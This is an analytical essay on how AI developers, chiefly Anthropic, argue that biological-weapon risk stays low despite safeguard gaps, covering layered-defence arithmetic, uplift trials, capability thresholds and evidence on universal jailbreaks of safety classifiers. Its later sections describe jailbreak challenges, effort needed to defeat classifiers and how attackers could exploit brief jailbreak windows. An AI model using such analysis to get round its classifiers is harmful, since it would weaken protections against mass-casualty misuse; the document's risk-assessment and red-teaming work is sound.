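Suppose a classifier and account monitoring each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If every attack that evades the classifier also evades the monitoring, 10 per cent get through, and the monitoring adds no protection.

Whether safeguards fail independently matters more as layers are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion times, but if the layers always fail together, that rises to one time in ten. The paper is about giving AI systems safe goals and behaviour rather than preventing people from misusing them, but the same arithmetic applies. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded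 that the techniques share many weaknesses.

Most real safeguards probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. If a single fault defeats every layer 2 per cent of the time, and the layers otherwise fail independently, two layers that each miss 10 per cent will together miss about 2.7 per cent, and ten such layers will still miss about 2 per cent. The developer would then gain far more by finding the shared fault than by adding an eleventh layer.

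Engineers have long known that independence is a risky assumption. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs make different mistakes. According to Ganssle, who writes about software engineering, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification, and each program ran through a million tests. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but only for the problem they had set.

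A developer also cannot easily establish independence by testing. It would need about 3,000 realistic attacks without a joint failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that two layers fail together less than once in 1,000 attacks. It would need about 30 billion to support the one-in-ten-billion figure. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

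AI safeguards can also fail together because AI models help to make them. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples written by a model. If that model fails to recognize a certain kind of request as dangerous, it may answer such requests itself and also leave them out of the classifier's training examples. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable. A second model may therefore be a weaker check than it used to be.

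Sometimes one event disables several layers that have nothing else in common. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of a bomb with four safety mechanisms, which fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the break-up made two more useless. A less dramatic example is the contractor platforms that ran without Anthropic's classifiers for eleven months. The February assessment might have exposed the missing classifiers, but according to The Next Web it "did not consider" the platforms as a risk surface, so neither the classifiers nor the review covered them.

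Anthropic found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping flaws, so a fix for one jailbreak may occasionally block others that nobody has discovered.

The layers most likely to be independent of a classifier are those outside the AI company. Guerra at RAND argues that developers should assume someone can get round any single safeguard. Her team's nine-measure strategy, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), also includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and tracing attacks to their source. A jailbreak does not disable screening at a DNA supplier. In the formula, screening lowers d because an attacker with the model's help may still fail to get materials, and the prospect of being traced lowers N by deterring people from trying. But these layers are not fully independent if the model can help an attacker plan around them.

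### Another factor has to be small

A developer can admit a gap and still call the risk low without contradiction if N or d is small for reasons unrelated to the safeguard that failed, the evidence for this does not depend on that safeguard, and the gap does not discredit the rest of the assessment.

A developer can test whether N or d is small enough by setting g to 1, as if there were no safeguards. For the weaker model in the table, the result is 0.0002 catastrophes a year, or 200 expected deaths. If the developer considers that low, it need not worry much about any particular gap. For the capable model, the result is 0.02 catastrophes a year, or 20,000 expected deaths, so whether the risk is low depends on the safeguards.

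*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term "inability safety case" for an argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer must instead base its argument on measures to prevent their misuse. In February, Anthropic used the inability argument for the older and weaker models that it keeps under its less strict protections, saying they would contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers.

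The argument is much harder to make for a model such as Claude Fable 5, which, according to Anthropic, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A developer can no longer assume that d is small, although doing well on those tasks does not prove that d is large, since an attacker must also do the physical work. If d were 0.01 and a gap had raised g to 0.5, the risk would stay at 0.001 catastrophes a year only if N were 0.2, or one serious attempt every five years.

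### The evidence has to survive the gap

Serious attempts are probably rare. Biosecurity professionals interviewed by Abi Olvera for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* said that biological weapons are hard to make and not very useful. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can usually do more with a bomb or a gun for less effort. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, and hardly anyone with those skills wants to use them for mass murder.

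None of this evidence comes from a classifier, but some of it is reliable only if the safeguards work. The historical record reflects a world in which most people who wanted a biological weapon could not make one. If some of them never tried because it was too difficult, a model that made it easier could increase the number of attempts. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making much the same point about malicious people of average ability. Past attempts are therefore a good guide to N only while the safeguards keep these people from getting the model's help. The evidence that biological weapons are hard to control is less affected by a gap, because a chatbot doesn't make a virus easier to aim.

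Evidence from a developer's own monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, but it includes only cases the company noticed, so they are a minimum. Seeing no attacks is useful evidence only if the developer would have detected any that occurred. If investigators rely on the classifier for alerts, a platform without one will produce no alerts, however many people misuse it.

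### The gap must not discredit the assessment

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a very low risk estimate is suspect when the chance of a mistake in the argument behind it is much larger than the estimate.

Suppose a developer estimates 0.0001 catastrophes a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its assessment is badly wrong and the true figure is 0.01. The combined estimate is about 0.0006. If discovering a gap raises the chance of such an error to 20 per cent, the combined estimate more than triples to about 0.0021, even if nobody ever used the gap.

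How much a gap should lower confidence depends on what it reveals about the developer's methods. A jailbreak found through a bug bounty is the kind of failure the bounty exists to find. A platform missing from the assessment is more worrying, because every claim about where the safeguards run depends on the list of platforms. It also matters who found the problem. The Next Web reported that Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. The company responded within 90 minutes, but its own checks had not detected the access.

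The number of gaps a developer discloses is by itself a poor guide to risk, because a company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may appear less competent than one that hardly looks. Treating every admission as a reason to distrust the whole assessment would also discourage companies from disclosing gaps.

### N and d are guesses too

A sceptic can object that this reasoning moves the uncertainty without reducing it, because the developer knows its safeguards have failed and excuses the failure with two numbers that nobody can measure.

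The numbers are very uncertain. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* rates the available evidence as "low" both for the share of people who would attempt an attack and for their chance of success in the laboratory, which are close to N and d. For a highly capable AI system without safeguards, it gives a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could already misuse a viral genome. One estimated thousands or tens of thousands and the other fewer than a hundred, partly because they disagreed about whether someone could work unnoticed.

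The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true rate were one a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be only 5 per cent. But at a rate of 0.01 a year the chance is 97 per cent, and at 0.0001 it is 99.97 per cent. A few years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no help in deciding between the two lower rates, although one is a hundred times the other.

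*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, offers a partial reply by arguing that decision-makers often have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A developer has to decide whether to keep a model available, and refusing to estimate N and d would not make that decision better informed.

Whatever the values of N and d, a gap that raises g from 0.05 to 0.5 and changes nothing else makes the risk ten times higher. Whether the higher risk is still low depends on the guesses for N and d, so a developer needs to consider the whole range. In the GovAI report, the yearly chance of an epidemic with unrestricted AI help runs from 0.15 per cent to about 13 per cent. With g at 0.5, the AI-related part would be less than 0.1 per cent a year at the bottom of that range and about 6 per cent at the top. A developer could defend calling the bottom figure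 low, but it would need strong evidence to rule out the top one.

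## The argument that the model cannot help enough

A developer can argue that its model would help an attacker very little even with every safeguard switched off. A gap in the safeguards would then add little risk, because d, the amount by which the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success, would be small however easily attackers got that help. In February 2026 Anthropic relied on this argument for its older models' contribution to known weapons, and for all its models' contribution to novel weapons.

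The argument depends on tests of models without safeguards. The tests have to resemble what an attacker would do, show that the models give little help, and cover models as capable as those now in use.

### Planning an attack in two days

In Anthropic's most direct test, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet but no Claude models, while others used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Consultants at Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In Anthropic's February report, the control group scored 25 per cent and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, a little below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for ASL-3 protections. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times.

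All the participants' plans contained critical failures, so probably none would have worked as written. That supports the argument, but the scores are less reassuring. With a control score of 25 per cent, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, which is well within the margin of error for Opus 4's score. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had scored 22 per cent, the same Opus 4 plans would have exceeded the threshold.

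A rubric score is also not a probability of success. A plan that scores 63 per cent but contains one fatal mistake will fail, just as a plan that scores 25 per cent will. But if the attacker later finds and corrects the mistake, the better plan may be much more useful than one would expect from the scores.

Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter protections anyway. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in the February report, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3 protections. The trial wasn't needed to choose safeguards for Opus 4.6, which was going to get those protections whatever the result. But skipping it left Anthropic without a measurement of how much the model would help if the safeguards failed. The company has run other uplift trials since, including two listed in the Claude Mythos Preview system card,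 on virology protocols and catastrophic biology scenarios.

### Answering virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of specialised virology questions, many with images. Models outscored the experts on it some time ago.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Virology experts | 22.1% |
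| Novices with the internet and AI models | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |

The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared people with and without models on several sets of biology problems. Its main finding is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of roughly three and a half. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

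The scores in the table come from separate studies, so small differences mean little. But the gap between novices with a model and models alone is large, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also found across its other tests that people often did worse with a model than the model did by itself. They may have asked the wrong questions, or rejected good answers because they couldn't recognise them.

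These results make it very hard to argue that models lack the knowledge. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anyone who still argues that uplift is small has to base the argument on limits to what people can do with the answers.

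### Working in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly in a randomised trial for the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and graders did not know which group the work came from.

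Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). This is the best public evidence that a novice with an unguarded model still usually fails.

The trial is weaker evidence that the model made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few did that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

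People who had the models did better on most of the more detailed measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing and maintaining cells, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely effect was therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with a somewhat lower chance of success or with more than double the chance.

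A modest benefit on each task could become a large one over a whole project. If an attacker had to complete three independent tasks and a model made success on each 1.42 times as likely, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. The trial showed little sign of this compounding. Its pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times the rate without a model, partly because models were of no evident use on one of them.

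The trial is also old for this field. For most of it, the strongest models available were o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days. Anthropic has since released several more generations of models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reads Anthropic's general capability index as showing that Claude Mythos 5.2 is almost twice as likely to succeed at a given task as Mythos 5.1, which was only a few months old. The index does not measure help in a laboratory, but a developer would still need new evidence before applying the 2025 result to a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warned that their result might not be a suitable worst-case estimate even for 2025.

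### Why the tests disagree

A model can score higher than experts on a test, more than double the score of a novice's plan, and still make no clear difference in the laboratory. One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A text-based model may convey such skill poorly. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

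Weak elicitation, where users get less out of a model than it could give, may also be to blame. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. In the cell task, people who used the models more were no more successful, so the problem was probably not just a lack of effort. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the background to spot a wrong answer or to know what to ask next.

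The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The analysis concluded that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. In the task on which models were of no evident use, participants had to choose the right DNA and reagents, and the models frequently got both wrong. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a model in the cell task, which experts had expected to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge.

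How long the result will hold depends largely on why novices fail. A better chatbot may not help them much if they lack hands-on practice, but the next model may fix the problem if they fail because the chatbot recommends the wrong reagent. The trial contains evidence of both causes, so a developer that cites it to support a low estimate of d for a newer model is assuming that the newer model still makes such errors.

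Every study also used proxy tasks, which resemble parts of making a weapon without being dangerous. Proxies can make an attacker's success look more or less likely than it is. The laboratory trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker who had to obtain everything and combine the steps. But participants worked for only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. An attacker with a year to work would have none of these restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it was hard to judge from its own proxies how much a model would help someone pursuing a complex project over months, and that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

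### From a test score to a death toll

None of these studies measures d. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, also wrote the GovAI report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an attempt to convert capability evaluations into risk assessments. It starts with the share of people who could make a virus only with a model's help, then estimates how many of them would try, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. In the scenario described earlier, a model enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

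The conversion shows how small an uplift would have to be before a developer could ignore it. If deaths rise in proportion to the share of people enabled, an extra 1 per cent would still mean about 1,200 deaths a year. The laboratory trial cannot distinguish an increase that small from zero. Its results are compatible with anything from about 10 percentage points fewer people finishing when they used a model to about 7 points more. They count against an increase as large as 10 points for the models and conditions of 2025. But researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to reliably detect an increase of 1 point.

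The first step in the conversion is the weakest. No test yet measures what share of graduates a developer's model would enable, so an analyst has to choose a number, and experts who agree on the test scores can choose very different ones. Even so, the method makes the disagreement visible, because someone who thinks the risk is low has to say which of the shares is small and why.

Relative uplift can hide the same problem. If a novice working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a model triples it, d is only 0.0002. If a trained biologist already has a 5 per cent chance and the model raises it by only a fifth, d is 0.01, which is fifty times as large. A test that compares novices with and without a model provides almost no evidence about how much the model helps a trained biologist.

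### "We could not rule it out"

Saying that a model cannot help enough is a stronger claim than saying that tests found no dangerous help. To support it, a developer needs a test that is sensitive enough to detect the amount of help that would matter and does not detect it. The laboratory trial would have missed a doubling of the odds about two-thirds of the time.

In May 2025 Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Sonnet 4, but not for Opus 4. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it designated ChatGPT agent as High. This uncertainty is a good reason to add safeguards, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. But it doesn't justify being relaxed when those safeguards fail, since the developer still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

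The doubt lowers the expected risk somewhat. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that d is 0.01 and an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.0001. The expected value of d is then about 0.002, a fifth of the higher figure but twenty times the lower one. With two serious attempts a year, a large gap that raises g to 0.5, and a million deaths from a successful attack, the expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year. Nearly all of them come from the 20 per cent chance that d is 0.01. To justify ignoring the gap, the developer would need better evidence that this chance is far below 20 per cent.

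### Known weapons after CB-1

The argument still works reasonably well for the less capable models that Anthropic keeps under its less strict ASL-2 protections, though not always by a wide margin. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of these models, scored 0.76 on a long virology task where the ASL-3 threshold was 0.8.

Anthropic no longer makes this argument for its stronger models. In February it wrote that the models under ASL-3 protections "potentially" met the CB-1 threshold, with high uncertainty. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, and again treated it as if it could. It then lists the classifiers, access controls and other protections, which it says make the risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible".

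The conclusion that the risk from known weapons is low therefore depends on the safeguards. If one of them has a gap, Anthropic cannot rely on the claim that the model would not have helped much, because it chose the safeguards on the assumption that the model might. It can still use the capability evidence as part of a larger case. If practical difficulties stop 19 novices out of 20, d falls, and this could keep the risk low if attempts are also few and gaps are short-lived. But Anthropic would have to defend each of those factors with evidence from models as strong as its own.

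### Novel weapons

For novel weapons, the verdict on risk has depended much more on the model's inability to help. The automated tests behind the February rating did not obviously support the judgement that Opus 4.6 could give little help. On questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. It passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower threshold on all six. Anthropic treated these results only as general indications of risk.

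Mythos 5.1 also did very well on the automated tests, although Anthropic placed it below CB-2. One test involved analysing and designing genetic sequences that were new to both the model and the human participants. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of the 57 participants, who came from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

The case against CB-2 came mostly from people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. According to Anthropic, the model rarely produced original ideas, tended to return to the same design whatever the prompt, and accepted a user's weak framing of a problem. It also stated guessed figures confidently. Errors were more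 likely to go uncorrected when the user lacked the expertise to challenge them.

These weaknesses are real, but they hinder the attackers in this threat model less than they hinder novices. A well-funded team of recent PhDs could catch many of the model's errors and supply some of the judgement it lacks. Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses. That work suggests that skilled users can get past at least some of the limitations, but it does not show that a general chatbot could replace the scientists.

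One of Anthropic's exercises also suggests that the model can substitute for expertise. It paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and the other three were generalists. The specialists did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist beat one of the specialists on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. The exercise had only five teams, a defensive task and no laboratory work, so it could not establish that the model replaces scarce experts in weapons development. But Anthropic still had to weigh this evidence against the experts' low scores.

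The experts' scores also come from very few people. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Most of the testers used an earlier version of the model without refusal training, which Anthropic suspects had worse judgement than the released one. If so, the tests understated what an attacker could get from the released model after a jailbreak.

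Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell below CB-2, but said this level of evaluation would be too shallow for more powerful models. They objected that the decision depended on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no independent party appeared to have checked the chemical and biological conclusions before release. They also suspected that the sequence-design test had understated the model's ability, because the human participants had more resources. Independent checking is possible without publishing dangerous details. SecureBio had already reviewed an unredacted version of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report, and described its review as "the first of its kind".

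### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Whether Mythos 5 and its successors fall below CB-2 also depends on the wording Anthropic adopted in May 2026. To "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, a model must let a well-resourced team design, test and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

The case for the change is reasonable. Any good research assistant significantly helps a team of biologists, if only by reading the literature quickly, so the old wording might soon have covered every capable model without helping Anthropic identify the especially dangerous ones. If a shortage of top specialists holds weapons programmes back, it makes sense to ask whether a model removes that shortage. In his commentary on the August report, thezvi accepted substitution as a reasonable main scenario. He also argued that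 developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they will never adopt strict ones.

He objected that the new wording covers only substitution. A model might let a team work several times faster, try more designs or manage with fewer people, and so make a weapon more likely without replacing any particular expert. He also thought developers should need much stronger reasons than they now do to relax a threshold, particularly when a model is about to cross it. An if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before there is commercial pressure to avoid it.

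The August report partly supports this objection. According to The Next Web, it says that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They would probably have met the old one. The change seems to have reduced protection less than this suggests, because Anthropic extended its safeguards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to cover more dual-use biology research anyway. But Anthropic described this as a conservative choice, which it could reverse more easily than a commitment.

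The new wording also means that a developer can no longer conclude that an unguarded model would add little risk just because it is below CB-2. Under the old definition, a model below CB-2 did not help significantly, which is close to saying that d is small. Under the new one, it may help a great deal. Suppose a well-resourced team has a 5 per cent chance of developing a novel weapon on its own, and a model doubles that chance by speeding up the work without replacing any specialist. The model stays below CB-2, yet d is 0.05, five times the figure for the capable model in the earlier example. The developer therefore has to show separately that the help is small, or rely on safeguards, as it does for known weapons.

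### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, along with Fable 5.2, a general-use version of the same model with classifiers that block most biology research tasks (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

The system card, which thezvi quotes at length, describes another 16-hour exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. By that estimate, and assuming eight-hour working days, participants worked about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in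 time without the model.

The quality of the work was much less impressive. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team with expertise in the subject. The model still overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. These failures count heavily against CB-2 under the "functionally substitute" wording, though the time saved would be hard to dismiss under "significantly help".

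thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic's scores rise with each model, and each time the company has judged that the increase is not enough. He suspects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, and is not convinced that these tests would give warning before it happened. A developer could answer part of this by publishing, before it tests the next model, the feasibility score or the performance by non-specialists that it would accept as evidence of substitution. Without such a figure, "not yet" is a judgement that outsiders can agree or disagree with but cannot check.

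## The argument that attackers rarely get sustained help

Anthropic does not assume that its strongest models would be of little use to an attacker, so its case that the risk from known weapons is low depends on keeping their help out of reach. It has to show that g, the chance that an attacker gets sustained and unblocked help, is small. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the original argument, and the company updated it in the February 2026 Risk Report. It has five premises:

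1. A novice who wants to make a known weapon needs dozens of answers from a model, spread over weeks or months.
2. While the classifiers are running, only a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate and detailed can supply that much help.
3. Publicly known jailbreaks of this kind are rare.
4. Anthropic finds and fixes the ones that turn up.
5. An attacker is unlikely to get sustained help by any other route.

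The argument doesn't require the classifiers to work every time. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected new weaknesses to emerge. A jailbreak that works for only a few days, or makes the answers much worse, is compatible with the argument.

### Dozens of answers over months

Anthropic decided what kind of attacker to expect after consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and others. Making a biological weapon is complex and takes months, and the company expects that a non-expert would need guidance throughout. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher whose team tests safeguards for leading developers gave much the same reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks. This reasoning rests on expert judgement, and Anthropic cites no experiment measuring how many answers an attacker needs. It also keeps its detailed threat models internal.

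A novice might instead get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic said it had no confident view on this, though it thought someone with months to work would gain far more from repeated help. Its own planning trial gives some support to both possibilities. Two days with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards more than doubled people's scores, but an attacker following one of their flawed plans would probably have had to return to the model to find out what had gone wrong.

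thezvi objects that an attacker may have only one or a few bottlenecks, and that a single conversation could remove one. He also rejects the suggestion, which he found in the August 2026 Risk Report, that the models' poor strategic judgement makes this unlikely. An attacker may be missing a specific piece of knowledge and have no need of strategic advice. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lends him some support. In the task where the models often recommended the wrong DNA and reagents, a single correct answer might have been worth more than weeks of conversation.

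One answer helps an attacker more if they are already close to succeeding. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a trained biologist has a 95 per cent chance at nine of them and a 5 per cent chance at the tenth. Their chance of finishing is about 3 per cent. One good answer that raises their chance at the tenth step to 50 per cent raises their chance of finishing to more than 30 per cent. A novice with an even chance at every step would finish about once in 1,000 attempts, and an answer that raised their chance at one step to 95 per cent would increase that only to about twice in 1,000.

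thezvi's objection is therefore strong for people who can nearly succeed already, and much weaker for the novices Anthropic had in mind. Concentrating on novices was reasonable in 2025. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*, Anthropic considers its models from that year to have been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. A biologist with an hour's access to one of those might get the single answer that matters.

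If attackers need only a short exchange, Anthropic falls back on the argument that its classifiers block both short and long dangerous exchanges, though it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. In its 2025 tests, the release version of the classifiers blocked 98.3 per cent of attacks that had extracted detailed answers from an early version. If the other 1.7 per cent got through by luck, an attacker would need about 60 attempts to get one answer and about 3,000 to get 50.

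### What it takes to find a universal jailbreak

The evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes mostly from people Anthropic invited or paid to look for them. In the original study of the company's safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, by Sharma and colleagues, 405 invited testers could attack an early version. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

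In February 2025 Anthropic opened another version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. One of the four used a single universal jailbreak, and another came close to doing so. Each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

That is good evidence that the task is hard, but it doesn't show how many people would manage it in six months. Fifty hours is a heavy workload for one week, but an attacker planning a long project could easily spend several times as much. On the other hand, the contestants had an automatic grader that scored their answers. They needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback to get through the sixth question, and even those who had already answered seven questions spent three hours or more on the last one. A novice attacker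 would have no such grader and might not notice when a jailbroken model gave a wrong or incomplete answer.

Anthropic warned that it had not tested its deployed classifiers in this way. They are smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to beat. They also have to cover biology, and biological questions may be easier or harder to get past them than the chemical questions in the challenge. The automated tests were more encouraging. On the same set of attacks, the release version blocked 98.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent for the system from the original study.

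### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A universal jailbreak is of limited use if the answers it produces are vague or wrong. Anthropic scored the contestants' successful answers for details that an unguarded model usually gives. Across the eight questions, they scored about 69 per cent as high as the unguarded model's answers. The jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one question, at 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic described the unguarded scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic also pointed out that the contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so anyone who kept asking might have got some of the missing detail.

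A small trial provides better evidence. Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology to spend up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak got answers from the guarded model, but they were of little use. That group's plans were no better than the internet group's, even though the jailbreak group was given an extra day because of technical problems. The people with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups.

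Anthropic warned against assuming that the same is true of every jailbreak. By February 2026 it knew of more jailbreaks and said that, based on "limited testing", most appeared to make answers worse, sometimes substantially. An attacker who can choose between jailbreaks will use a good one, so the smallest loss of quality matters more than the average. Anthropic has published no trial of its most effective known jailbreak.

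The argument also depends on which jailbreaks count as "highly effective", and this is unclear. In 2025 Anthropic conceded that a jailbreak might still qualify if it made the answers only slightly worse, and that it often could not tell whether the loss was that small. Anthropic later proposed a way to grade the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, but acknowledged that no agreed framework for this existed. A company that reports no highly effective jailbreaks may have found none, or may have used a definition that narrowly excludes the ones it found.

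### One day in five to ten

In its 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Over a 180-day project, one day in five to ten is 18 to 36 days of access. An attacker who needs 50 answers and can use ten a day needs only five of those days.

The days of access also have to come when the attacker can use them. Suppose these days come in blocks of equal length at regular intervals, and the attacker may get stuck at any time. The average wait for help is then as follows.

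| Length of each period of access | Average wait at one day in ten | Average wait at one day in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 2 days |
| 6 days | 24 days | 10 days |
| 18 days | 73 days | 29 days |

Frequent short periods of access help an attacker more than rare long ones with the same total time. If Anthropic fixed every jailbreak within a day but a new one appeared every ten days, someone who got stuck 20 times would lose about 80 days. That serious delay might make some people give up, but it would not stop a patient attacker. Rare long periods would be a bigger obstacle, unless the attacker could save up questions and ask them all at once.

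So the estimate supports calling working jailbreaks "rare" only in the sense that there probably won't be one on a particular day. Someone who kept checking for six months would almost certainly find one. If a working jailbreak were actually available one day in ten, Anthropic could not argue that attackers rarely had the opportunity, though it could still argue that the risk was low because the jailbroken answers were poor, or because few people try and most of them fail anyway.

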